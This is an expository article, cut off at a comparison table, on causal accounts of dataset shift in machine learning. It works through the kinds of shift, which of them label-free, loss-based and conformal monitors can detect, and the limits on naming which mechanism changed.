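# Causal accounts of which kinds of dataset shift are detectable

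## Dataset shift as a change in a causal mechanism

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data it is used on. For example, a spam filter may receive new kinds of spam, or a model that predicts sepsis well at one hospital may be moved to another with different patients and monitoring equipment. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gave the subject its name and collected such problems under one definition. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the features X, which the model receives, and the label Y, which it predicts. Formally, dataset shift is any difference between P(X, Y) in training and in use.

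Textbook learning theory assumes that training and deployment data come from the same distribution, and its guarantees lapse when they don't. Causal accounts try to make up for some of this loss by describing a dataset as the output of several mechanisms, such as the way a disease produces symptoms or the way a scanner turns a body into an image. They treat a shift as a change to one of these mechanisms. The position of the changed mechanism among the others determines whether the change can be seen in the data, and whether anyone can identify it or correct for it.

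### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) stands for the distribution of Y given X. Each of the four factors has a kind of shift to go with it.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model trained on younger patients is used on an older population, but patients of the same age and blood pressure have the same risk as before. In label shift, also called prior or prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. An epidemic might make an infection more common, while infected people cough and run fevers as often as before. In conditional shift, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays the same, as when a new scanner makes the same tumours look different. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, and in the pure case P(X) stays the same, as when a bank adopts a new lending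 rule and rejects an application it would have approved last year.

Other papers use these terms differently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one that required P(Y|X) to change, the opposite of the usual meaning. Their own "concept shift" includes a change in P(X|Y) when the label causes the features. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a survey, uses the term "conditional shift" for that change, while Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) call it "anti-causal features shift" in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

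Researchers also disagree about how often the pure kinds occur. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors change because they consider these shifts rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

Concept shift is also hard to define. If the training data stop at age seventy and the new population includes ninety-year-olds, the training data contain no P(Y|X) for ninety-year-olds to compare with the new one. The ordinary definition works where the training and test inputs overlap, but *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that a change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined when they do not cover the same range of values. It proposes a replacement measure that remains well defined.

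### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and some noise. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, the equation for variable Xᵢ is

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ ("parents") are the direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ is the noise and fᵢ is a fixed function. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, so nobody may rearrange the equation to compute a cause from its effect. An arrow from each cause to each effect turns the equations into a causal graph. If the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent of each other, the joint distribution factorises into one term per variable:

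P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁|PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ|PAₙ)

Each term is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of one variable given its direct causes. If a variable has no causes in the model, its term is just its own distribution. Requiring independent noise rules out hidden confounders, which are unmeasured common causes of two or more variables.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the factorisation with weather stations. Altitude A affects average temperature T, so the causal factorisation is P(A) P(T|A). P(A) differs between Austria and Switzerland because they have different mixes of high and low stations. P(T|A) should be much the same in both, because the same physics makes high places cold. One can also factorise the joint distribution as P(T) P(A|T), which is equally valid as probability theory, but then both factors differ between the countries.

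In this picture, shifts are interventions. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and cuts the arrows into it. A soft intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others as they were, so the variable keeps its causes but responds to them differently. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal et al., 2026) gives the example of a patient who builds up resistance to a drug. The dose still affects the outcome, but through a different function. An intervention does not require an experimenter, since ageing equipment or a mutating virus can also change a mechanism. Most of the changes the paper classifies are soft interventions. The exception is structural drift, in which the arrows change, as when a new tax starts to influence demand that used to depend on price alone.

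Butler and colleagues represent the same idea by adding a square node to the graph. The node indexes environments, which are settings, such as a hospital or a year, where the data come from one fixed distribution. An arrow runs from the node to every variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. For example, a wider lung cancer screening policy finds patients earlier, before they have lost much weight, so the arrow runs from the policy to weight loss.

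### Causal and anticausal learning

A predictor can work with or against the direction of causation. In causal learning it predicts an effect from its causes (X → Y), and in anticausal learning it predicts a cause from its effects (Y → X). The terms come from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). Its standard example of anticausal learning is recognizing handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 leads the hand to produce the image, so the label causes the features. Its example of causal learning is predicting splicing, the cutting and joining of genetic transcripts, from the genomic sequence on which the splicing machinery acts.

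The causal direction between X and Y determines which of the four shifts change a single mechanism. In causal learning the mechanisms are P(X) and P(Y|X), so covariate shift and pure concept shift each change one of them. In anticausal learning the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X|Y), so label shift and conditional shift each change one. Moreno-Torres and colleagues include the direction in their definitions, so covariate shift occurs only in X → Y problems and prior shift only in Y → X problems.

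The joint distribution of two variables does not by itself determine which one causes the other. Any such distribution factorises both ways, so drawing X and then Y given X produces the same distribution as drawing Y and then X given Y. Writing down structural equations does not help, because, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, unrestricted noise can act as a switch between arbitrarily different functions. Extra assumptions can make the direction identifiable. If the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise, such a model generally fits in only one direction, though a linear function with Gaussian noise fits in both.

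In practice, the causal direction usually comes from knowledge of the subject, and experts can disagree about it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as a typical X → Y problem because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, treat mobile phone fraud as Y → X because fraudsters and legitimate customers are two populations that each generate their own behaviour. Any conclusion about which shifts a fraud classifier can detect depends on which direction is assumed.

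### The independent mechanisms assumption

The factorisation alone would allow every mechanism to change whenever one does, so causal accounts also assume that the mechanisms are independent. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) divides this assumption into two parts: changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about the rest. With one cause and one effect, P(effect|cause) therefore gives no information about P(cause), and a change in either is no reason to expect a change in the other.

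The case for the assumption rests on plausibility. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the basic splicing machinery may be stable across species whose genomes differ, so a model of splicing should still work when the genome changes. Schölkopf also gives the example of the Beuchet chair, an optical illusion in which two separate objects look like one chair from a single vantage point. Vision ordinarily relies on objects being independent of the viewer's position, and it fails at that point because the arrangement violates this independence. The example supports the assumption, which is useful because it mostly holds, but also shows that someone can build a case where it fails.

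The assumption also implies an asymmetry between cause and effect. Suppose a cause X lies between 0 and 1 and has an effect Y = f(X), where f always rises but is steep in some places and flat in others. If the steepness of f is unrelated to where the values of X are dense, Y tends to concentrate where f is flat, because many values of X map to nearby values of Y there. P(Y) therefore contains information about the shape of f, and so about the anticausal rule from Y to X, even though P(X) contains no information about f.

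Schölkopf and von Kügelgen add the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which states that small changes in a distribution usually affect only one or a few mechanisms. Much later work relies on it. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) allows for hidden confounders and selective data collection, but still assumes that the underlying shifts are independent and sparse. Both assumptions look weakest where people design a mechanism with knowledge of its inputs. For example, if a bank tightens its lending rule because riskier customers have begun to apply, P(X) and P(Y|X) change together for a single reason. How well independence holds in real data is an empirical question, and the only evidence in the 2012 paper was a re-analysis of published benchmarks.

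### Origins of the causal framing

Schölkopf traces the core of the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 assumed that changing one equation of a model leaves the others unchanged. In machine learning, the idea came up in a dispute over ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. Supporters held that a curve does not change when one class becomes more common. Geoffrey Webb and Kai Ming Ting objected, using the example of a golfer who plays if the weather is pleasant and the diary is free. If the golfer starts playing more often, something about the weather or the diary has probably changed, and the error rates will change too. Fawcett and Flach replied that this holds for X → Y problems, where the features cause the class. In a Y → X problem such as infection, the class can become more common while each patient's symptoms stay the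 same, unless the organism mutates.

Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the 2009 collection gave the field a catalogue of kinds of dataset shift, with a graphical model for each. The catalogue includes covariate shift, prior probability shift and sample selection bias, in which the way people gather data favours some cases over others. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Storkey with the basic covariate and prior cases, and in 2012 they added a reason to expect them. Under independent mechanisms, a change in P(X) in a causal problem gives no grounds for thinking that P(Y|X) has changed, and the same holds for P(Y) and P(X|Y) in an anticausal problem. They also worked through harder cases, such as a shift in the inputs of an anticausal problem, which need further assumptions about the noise.

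### Why statistical labels and causes do not match

Dataset shifts are named after factors of a distribution, but a single causal change can alter several factors at once. Suppose 90 percent of infected people have a fever, as do 5 percent of everyone else. When 1 percent of the population is infected, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a feverish person has the infection at 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent. If an epidemic raises the infected share to 10 percent, the chance becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67 percent. This is label shift, because the infected share changed while the infection still causes fever as it did before. But P(Y|X), the probability of infection given fever, has more than quadrupled. An analyst who compared only P(Y|X) before and after might report concept shift and look for a mutation in the organism.

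P(Y|X) generally changes under label shift, conditional shift and concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* obscures this when it ranks shifts by difficulty. The survey says that existing methods can often partly correct label shift and conditional shift, but fail under concept shift because P(Y|X) changes. Label shift is easier to correct because P(X|Y) stays the same, so only the class frequencies need to be re-estimated.

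Conversely, the same statistical change can have different causes. Butler and colleagues list three origins for a change in P(Y|X): the causal mechanism changed, the distribution of a hidden confounder changed, or selection distorted the relationship. Barboza and colleagues give an example of the second. Severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so if severe illness becomes more common, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment is just as effective.

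P(X|Y) can change for more than one reason. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) places the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, between the disease and the image. A manifestation shift is then a change in how the disease alters the body, and an acquisition shift is a change in how the machine records the body. Both alter P(X|Y), but only the acquisition shift is the scanner technician's responsibility. Fawcett and Flach had noticed a related problem with coarse labels. Phone customers include business users and teenagers, and if one group grows faster than the other, the typical behaviour of "legitimate customers" changes even though no individual customer behaves differently.

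Misdiagnosing a dataset shift leads to the wrong repair. In a hypothetical case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and the investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution. They try importance weighting, which corrects for covariate shift by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new inputs. It barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

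### Four questions, and the data for answering them

*Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical study of shift detection, separates three tasks: detecting a shift, characterising it, and judging whether it does harm. In causal terms, characterising a shift means identifying which mechanism changed. A fourth task is to determine whether the model of the world was wrong all along.

A mechanism can change without making a classifier less accurate than it was. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a classifier with one feature, normally distributed with variance 0.5 around −1.5 in one class and around 1.5 in the other. When the classes are equally common, the best dividing line is at 0. If the class centred on 1.5 grows to 80 percent of cases, the best line moves to about −0.23. The old line still misclassifies 1.7 percent of cases, as before, while the new one would misclassify 1.3 percent. The mechanism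 P(Y) has changed, but whether the change does harm depends on whether one compares the classifier with its own past performance or with the best classifier now available.

The fourth question concerns misspecified models, which cannot match the true process with any parameter values. A straight line fitted to a gentle stretch of a curve can fit well there but fail when the inputs move to where the curve bends, even though P(Y|X) has not changed. Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira, in a chapter of the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, show that ordinary maximum likelihood estimates become heavily biased under covariate shift if the model is misspecified. Storkey's chapter adds that covariate shift is not an issue if the conditional model is true. With finite data, it can still cause errors in that case, since a learner may favour simple functions that fit well only where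 the training inputs were dense.

Whether each question can be answered depends on the available data. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and richer data make more quantities identifiable. A label-free monitor has the least information, because it receives new inputs but not their true labels. Many deployed systems get labels late or in small numbers. A lender, for example, learns of a default months after granting the loan, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

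Labelled data from several environments let us compare mechanisms directly, as with the two sets of weather stations. A conditional distribution is invariant if it is the same in every environment, and a factor that is not invariant is a candidate for the mechanism that changed.

Intervening can provide information that passive observation may never contain. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Knocking out the first gene reduces the trait because that gene is a cause of it, but knocking out the second has no effect because that gene only shares a common cause with the trait. Similarly, a hospital that suspects its new scanner can scan the same patients on both the old and new machines.

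## Proofs about which changes show up in the data

A changed mechanism can be identified only if the change shows up in the data. The causal factorisation is enough to derive where a change can show up. Some changes don't show up in the inputs, however many inputs a monitor collects. Labels reveal more changes, but the usual ways of monitoring with labels miss others.

### How a change spreads through the graph

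Suppose the mechanism of one variable Xₖ changes from P(Xₖ|PAₖ) to P′(Xₖ|PAₖ) and the other mechanisms stay as they were. The new joint distribution differs from the old one in a single factor:

P′(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁|PA₁) × … × P′(Xₖ|PAₖ) × … × P(Xₙ|PAₙ)

To find the distribution of only some of the variables, one sums this product over all values of the others. The first to sum over are the descendants of Xₖ, meaning its effects, their effects and so on. Because the graph has no loops, at least one descendant has no effects of its own. That variable appears only in its own mechanism, a conditional distribution that sums to 1 whatever the values of the causes, so summing over the variable removes the factor. The same step removes the remaining descendants one by one, until Xₖ has no effects left in the product. Summing over Xₖ then removes the changed factor, leaving only mechanisms that did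 not change.

A change to one variable's mechanism can alter the distribution of that variable and its descendants, but the joint distribution of all the other variables stays the same. A monitor that receives only features can therefore detect the change only if it alters P(X), which requires the variable to be a feature or a direct or indirect cause of one.

For example, a health survey records the age A of a town's residents, whether they have an infection Y, and whether they have a fever F. Age affects the risk of infection and infection causes fever, so the joint distribution is P(A) P(Y|A) P(F|Y). A new vaccine then lowers the risk of infection, which changes P(Y|A). Summing over F removes P(F|Y), and then summing over Y removes the changed factor, which leaves P(A). The age distribution therefore stays the same, but fever becomes less common because fewer residents are infected.

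Barboza and colleagues derive the downstream effect from the law of total probability:

P(Xⱼ) = Σ P(Xⱼ|paⱼ) P(paⱼ)

where the sum runs over the values paⱼ of the direct causes of Xⱼ. A descendant can keep its own mechanism and still change its distribution, because its causes now take their values with different frequencies. A corollary in the same paper covers a change to the label's mechanism. If the label is a leaf, meaning that it has no effects in the graph, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. If the label is not a leaf, P(X) may change too, because the change can reach features that the label causes. In the vaccine example the label has an effect, fever, among the features. If the survey had recorded only age, the label would be a leaf and no analysis of the ages could reveal the vaccine.

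The rule also applies to hidden variables. When unrecorded severe illness becomes more common, it can change the link between treatment and recovery, but it also changes P(X) because more patients get the treatment. A hidden variable that affects only recovery, such as the quality of care at home, has no causal path to any feature, so a shift in it can change P(Y|X) just as much without changing P(X).

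### Causal and anticausal problems

In causal learning, the features cause the label, and the label is a leaf of the causal graph, meaning that it causes no other variable. If a bank tightens its lending rule and the same kinds of people keep applying, the distribution of application forms stays the same. That distribution changes only when the mix of applicants changes, which does not alter the lending rule. In a causal problem, monitoring the inputs can therefore detect covariate shift but not pure concept shift, which is the change that makes the learned rule wrong.

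In anticausal learning the label causes the features, so the distribution of the features contains both mechanisms:

P(X) = Σ P(X|y) P(y)

A change in either P(Y) or P(X|Y) can therefore reach the inputs. With two classes, one can compute how far the inputs move. If the share of class 1 rises from π to π′, the change in P(X) is

P′(X) − P(X) = (π′ − π) [P(X|1) − P(X|0)]

This difference is not zero if the two classes differ in their features. If the features of class 1 change and those of class 0 stay the same, the difference is π [P′(X|1) − P(X|1)], which is also not zero. For example, if a spammer who controls only the spam changes its style, the distribution of features across all incoming mail changes too.

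The inputs can still stay the same if both classes change together. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and spam and legitimate mail exchange styles completely. P(X|Y) has changed, but the overall mix of styles is the same, and a filter that was right about nearly every message is now wrong about nearly every one. This would take a remarkable coincidence, or someone who controls both kinds of mail, but it shows that the visibility rule identifies only where a change can appear, without guaranteeing that it will.

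An input monitor can therefore detect more changes in anticausal problems. But a rise in fevers could mean either that more people are infected or that the infection now causes fever more often, and telling these apart requires further assumptions.

### What no label-free monitor can detect

When P(X) stays the same, no label-free monitor can detect the change. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let T(X₁, …, Xₘ) be any statistic that a monitor computes from m independent new inputs.
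2. If P′(X) = P(X), the inputs have the same joint distribution as before the change, and therefore so does T.

An alarm set to go off when T exceeds some threshold is exactly as likely to go off after the change as before it. The monitor's detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate, and collecting more inputs doesn't help because the argument holds for any number of inputs m.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) makes this argument about credit scoring and fraud detection. Fraud labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive, and loan outcomes take one to three years. Until then, a lender can watch the applications and the model's scores, but the scores are computed from the applications, so they add no information about whether borrowers repay.

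The proof covers histogram comparisons, and also monitors that track a fixed model's predictions or confidence, because both are functions of X. It also covers monitors that retrain a model on each new batch. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) does this in its experiments with TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables. Its method also uses labelled cases, but those come from the old distribution, so the new inputs are still the only source of information about the change.

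The same reasoning rules out a remedy that Solozobov suggests, which is to watch for disagreement among several models as a sign that the decision boundary has moved even though the inputs look the same. If the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on X, so its rate cannot change unless the distribution of X does. Disagreement can help if the inputs did change in a way that cruder statistics missed, or if one of the models has learned from recent labels.

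Solozobov also ran four label-free monitors on 1.37 million Lending Club loans and flipped up to 25 percent of the default labels in later years, but none of the readings changed. This confirms that no labels had leaked into the monitoring code, but it adds no support to the proof, because monitors that don't use labels cannot respond to changes in the labels alone. The practical remedy is to obtain labels, for example by periodically auditing a sample of cases.

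### Injective conditionals

In an anticausal problem with more than two classes, a change in P(Y) alone can leave P(X) the same. Schölkopf and colleagues give the condition that rules this out. The mechanism P(X|Y) is an injective conditional if no two different label distributions produce the same distribution of features. In symbols,

Σ P(X|y) P(y) = Σ P(X|y) P′(y)

holds only when P(Y) = P′(Y). If the mechanism is injective and known, P(X) determines the class frequencies uniquely.

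When X and Y take finitely many values, the mechanism is a table with one column for each label and one row for each feature value. Schölkopf and colleagues note that such a table is injective exactly when it has full rank. Full rank here means that no column is a weighted combination of the others, which requires at least as many feature values as labels.

Suppose a test is positive in 90 percent of people with strain A of a virus, 50 percent with strain B and 10 percent with strain C. The table of these probabilities has three columns, one for each strain, but only two rows, positive and negative, so it cannot be injective. If the strains make up 20, 60 and 20 percent of infections, the positive rate is 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.50. If strain B then falls to 20 percent and the other two rise to 40 percent each, the rate is still 0.36 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.50, even though strain B has lost two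 thirds of its share. A second test that reacts mainly to strain B would add rows to the table and could make it injective.

For continuous variables, Schölkopf and colleagues consider an effect that equals a function of its cause plus independent noise. The conditional is injective if the function is one-to-one and the blurring by the noise is mathematically reversible. Blurring by Gaussian noise is reversible, but it severely reduces fine detail. If the effect is simply the cause plus Gaussian noise, a ripple in the cause's distribution with a wavelength of two noise standard deviations keeps only about 0.7 percent of its height in the effect's distribution, so no realistic sample would recover it, even though the information is present in principle.

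### How many cases a visible change needs

Injectivity guarantees that different class frequencies produce different inputs, but not that the difference is large. Suppose a blood marker is positive in 52 percent of sick people and 50 percent of healthy people. The two columns of the table differ, so the conditional is injective. If the share of sick people is 20 percent, the positive rate is

0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.504

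If the share rises to 50 percent, the positive rate becomes

0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.510

The disease is two and a half times as common, and the positive rate has risen by 0.006. Let p be the old rate, which the monitor knows, and p′ the new one. The standard error of a rate measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the difference equals two standard errors when

n = 4p(1 − p) / (p′ − p)²

This gives about 28,000 cases. With that many, a monitor that raises an alarm at two standard errors would detect the change only about half the time, because chance pushes the measured rate below the threshold as often as above it. If the monitor must also estimate the old rate from a sample, each sample needs about 56,000 cases.

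A stronger marker is positive in 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy. The same rise in prevalence moves its positive rate from 0.26 to 0.50, and about 14 cases are enough for a difference of two standard errors. The same mechanism changed by the same amount in both examples, but detecting the change with the weaker marker takes about two thousand times as many cases. The shift in the positive rate is the change in prevalence multiplied by the gap between the two groups' rates, and the number of cases required is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that shift.

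Sample size may also explain a discrepancy in the results of Barboza and colleagues. They changed the label's mechanism in three simulated graphs and reported no change in the inputs. In one of those graphs, however, the label directly causes two features, so the inputs can change under their own corollary. They compared windows of 200 cases, and at that size a rate near one half has to change by about 0.07 to differ by two standard errors.

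### Drift as dependence between data and time

Labels make it possible to look for changes that do not affect P(X). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of monitoring methods, treats the time T at which a case arrives as another random variable. Dataset shift in streaming data is usually called "drift". Under the survey's definition, a process has drift if there is a positive probability that two randomly chosen moments have different data distributions. This excludes differences so brief that no case would ever arrive during them.

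They prove that a process has no drift if and only if the data and the time are statistically independent. If the distribution is the same at every moment, knowing when a case arrived gives no information about its values, which is what independence means. Conversely, if time and data are independent, the distribution at almost every moment equals the overall average, so any two such moments match. An analyst can therefore detect drift by testing for independence. One way is to shuffle the timestamps many times to see how much apparent dependence arises by chance, then compare that with the dependence in the real order.

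The theorem applies to the features alone or to features and labels together. A change in P(Y|X) corresponds to a dependence between Y and T among cases with the same X. (The survey has "independence" here, but its definition requires "dependence".) T can also serve as the environment node in the causal graph. The features then depend on time only if a chain of arrows leads from T to a feature, as in the visibility rule.

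Even when the inputs depend on time, a monitor that checks features one at a time can miss the drift. According to the survey, drift can consist entirely of a change in the correlation between features. Suppose two sensors each read "high" half the time and always agree, but after a fault they always disagree. If each still reads "high" half the time, each sensor's histogram is unchanged, so the monitor finds nothing. A test on the pair of readings would find the fault almost immediately.

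### Why a model's loss can mislead

Many systems that learn from data streams look for drift by monitoring the model's loss. They test the current model on each new labelled case before training it on that case, and raise an alarm if the error rises. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) works out when this procedure is justified.

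Let L₁(h) and L₂(h) be the expected loss of a model h before and after a change, and let L₁* and L₂* be the lowest losses that any model in its class can reach. If h was the best model before the change, then L₁(h) = L₁*, and the change in its loss splits into two parts:

L₂(h) − L₁(h) = [L₂(h) − L₂*] + [L₂* − L₁*]

A loss monitor records only the sum of two quantities. The first, L₂(h) − L₂*, is how much retraining could reduce the loss, and the second, L₂* − L₁*, is how much harder the task itself has become.

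Hinder and colleagues prove that if the difficulty of the task stays constant, the loss rises exactly when a better model is available. This holds for any consistent learning algorithm, meaning one that gets arbitrarily close to the best model in its class as the data grow. If the task has become harder, the loss can rise even though no better model exists, and if it has become easier, the loss can stay flat even though one does.

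They give a small example of each error, using classifiers that predict 1 whenever a single feature is above some threshold. In one, the feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label always equals the feature, so a threshold at 1/2 makes no mistakes. Then a third of the labels flip at random. The loss rises from 0 to 1/3, but the threshold at 1/2 is still the best one. The alarm correctly signals a change in P(Y|X), but retraining would not reduce the loss.

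In the other example, there are four equally likely cases. The feature values are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and their labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two cases at 0 have different labels, so every threshold gets at least one case wrong, and a threshold at −1/2 reaches this minimum loss of 1/4. Then the case at 0 with label 1 moves to 1/2. The old threshold still gets one case in four wrong, so monitoring its loss would not detect the change, even though a threshold at 1/4 now gets every case right. (The paper gives the old threshold's loss as 1/2, but only one of the four cases is wrong.)

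The loss can also rise when P(Y|X) has not changed. Suppose a model errs on 5 percent of young patients and 20 percent of old ones. If the share of old patients grows from 20 to 60 percent, the overall error rises from 8 to 14 percent, even though the error rate within each age group stays the same.

For models with limited flexibility, the effect can be much stronger. Hinder and colleagues consider two features, x₁ and x₂, and a label that is positive when the features have the same sign. A linear classifier is first trained on cases with negative x₁ and correctly learns to predict "positive" when x₂ is negative. Later, all cases have positive x₁, and the classifier gets every one wrong. P(Y|X) is the same throughout, but no straight line fits both halves. They also prove that, for a sufficiently flexible class of binary classifiers under squared loss, P(Y|X) has changed if and only if no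 single model can do well in every period. A learner trained on only one period may still fail to find the model that works in all of them.

In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues conclude that loss is a reasonable signal for deciding when to update a model but is generally unsuitable for monitoring whether the world has changed. This conclusion is consistent with the proofs. For a team that cares only about accuracy, a shift that doesn't change the loss may be harmless, though the team could be missing a chance to improve.

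### Conformal blindness

A conformal test martingale is a monitor that scores how typical each new labelled case is, which is a finer use of labels than averaging all the errors. It turns each score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary capital and bets that the p-values will not be evenly spread. While exchangeability holds, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, so a large capital is strong evidence that the distribution has changed.

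Everything depends on the score. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, examines one that looks ideal, namely the true density of Y given X before any change. Suppose X and Y have a joint Gaussian distribution with means μ_X and μ_Y, standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y, and correlation ρ. Given X = x, Y is Gaussian with

mean μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X) and variance (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²

The density of Y is highest at this mean and falls off equally on both sides, so the score depends only on the size of the residual, the distance between the actual Y and the value predicted from x.

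Now move the means to μ′_X and μ′_Y and keep the standard deviations and the correlation. The conditional variance stays the same. The conditional mean stays the same for every x if

μ_Y − ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)μ_X = μ′_Y − ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)μ′_X

which rearranges to

μ′_Y − μ_Y = ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(μ′_X − μ_X)

This line is the regression line of Y on X, and it passes through the old centre of the data. If the whole dataset shifts along it, the residuals and scores keep the same distributions, so the p-values stay uniformly distributed and no betting strategy can profit from them.

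Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 cases before a change and 10,000 after it, with both standard deviations at 1, a correlation of 1/2 and a starting centre at (0, 0). With these settings, the monitor misses shifts along a line of slope 1/2 through the starting centre. Moving the centre to (2, 2), which is off this line, drove the monitor's capital above 10²⁵⁵. When the centre moved to (20, 10), which is on the line, the capital never grew, even though the old and new cases formed two completely separate clusters.

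In this construction P(Y|X) stays fixed and P(X) changes, so it is a covariate shift. The forecaster's prediction intervals keep their coverage and width, and Hallberg Szabadváry notes that the missed change is irrelevant to the predictions. An input monitor would detect the shift immediately, because X has moved by 20 standard deviations. Solozobov later described conformal blindness as the reverse, a change in the conditional relationship that preserves the marginal distribution, and cited it to support the limit on label-free monitors. That limit is real, but this construction is an example of the opposite case.

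*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) generalises the result. If the cases are independent and the score is a fixed function, no conformal test martingale that uses the score can detect a shift that preserves the score's distribution. The proof has the same form as the one for label-free monitors, with the score in place of X. The paper also splits the divergence between two distributions into a part that shows up in the scores and a hidden part, which consists of differences among cases with the same score.

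The hidden part can be large. In one demonstration, the score was the confidence of a digit classifier with 92.6 percent accuracy. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter on which the classifier was almost equally confident, and the monitor raised no alarm. Letters not matched in this way set it off quickly. The demonstration is therefore mainly a warning about adversaries who know the score, and does not show that natural shifts often go undetected. A score based on the ratio of the new density to the old one would leave nothing hidden, but it requires knowing the new distribution in advance.

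### Complementary blind spots

Input monitors and residual monitors tend to miss opposite changes. When P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, an input monitor misses the change, but the residuals usually shift. When the Gaussian cloud slides along its regression line, the inputs shift but the residuals keep the same distribution. Residual monitors miss covariate shift like this only when the noise is equally large everywhere. If forecasts are less accurate for older patients, an ageing population changes the distribution of the residuals too.

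The natural response is to run both. According to *What Changed?* (2026), recent conformal methods usually pair two monitors, each designed on its own, to tell concept shift apart from covariate shift that does harm. In the Gaussian example, Hallberg Szabadváry found that mixing the residual score with a measure of distance from the old centre was enough to detect the shift. Running several separate tests makes small changes harder to detect, because each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate down.

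A monitor of the inputs and a monitor of residual size can both miss a change in P(Y|X). As Hallberg Szabadváry points out, a score based on the size of the residual discards its sign. Suppose P(X) stays the same and each residual keeps its size but becomes positive, so that every outcome lies above its forecast. This changes P(Y|X) but leaves the distributions of the inputs and residual sizes, and therefore the mean squared error, the same. Adding 0.8 residual standard deviations to each forecast would cut that error by 64 percent. A monitor that tracked the average signed residual would need only about seven cases to detect a difference of two standard errors.

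## Proofs about naming the mechanism that changed

An input monitor that raises an alarm has detected a change in P(X), but changes to different mechanisms can produce the same new P(X). Only some of these changes call for a repair. An analyst with only unlabelled inputs needs assumptions to tell the changes apart.

### One positive rate and three explanations

Suppose that 20 percent of the patients in the training data have a disease, and a test is positive in 90 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy. The share of positive tests is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. A classifier that predicts disease whenever the test is positive misses 2 percent of all patients and wrongly flags another 16 percent, so its error is 18 percent. After deployment, 55 percent of tests are positive, and nobody has confirmed any of the new diagnoses yet.

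One explanation is covariate shift, in which only the mix of test results has changed. The chance of disease is still 0.18 / 0.34 = 0.53 after a positive test and 0.02 / 0.66 = 0.03 after a negative one. The mix could change this way if other clinics began referring patients because they had tested positive.

Label shift could also explain the 55 percent positive rate. If the test works as before and the prevalence is now π, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.55, which gives π = 0.5. Conditional shift could explain it as well. If the prevalence is still 20 percent and the test is still positive in 90 percent of the sick, the false positive rate f must satisfy 0.18 + 0.8f = 0.55, so f = 0.4625. A contaminated batch of test kits could raise the false positive rate in this way.

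| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 34% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Prevalence | 20% | 30.5% | 50% | 20% |
| Positive among the sick | 90% | 95.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Positive among the healthy | 20% | 37.2% | 20% | 46.25% |
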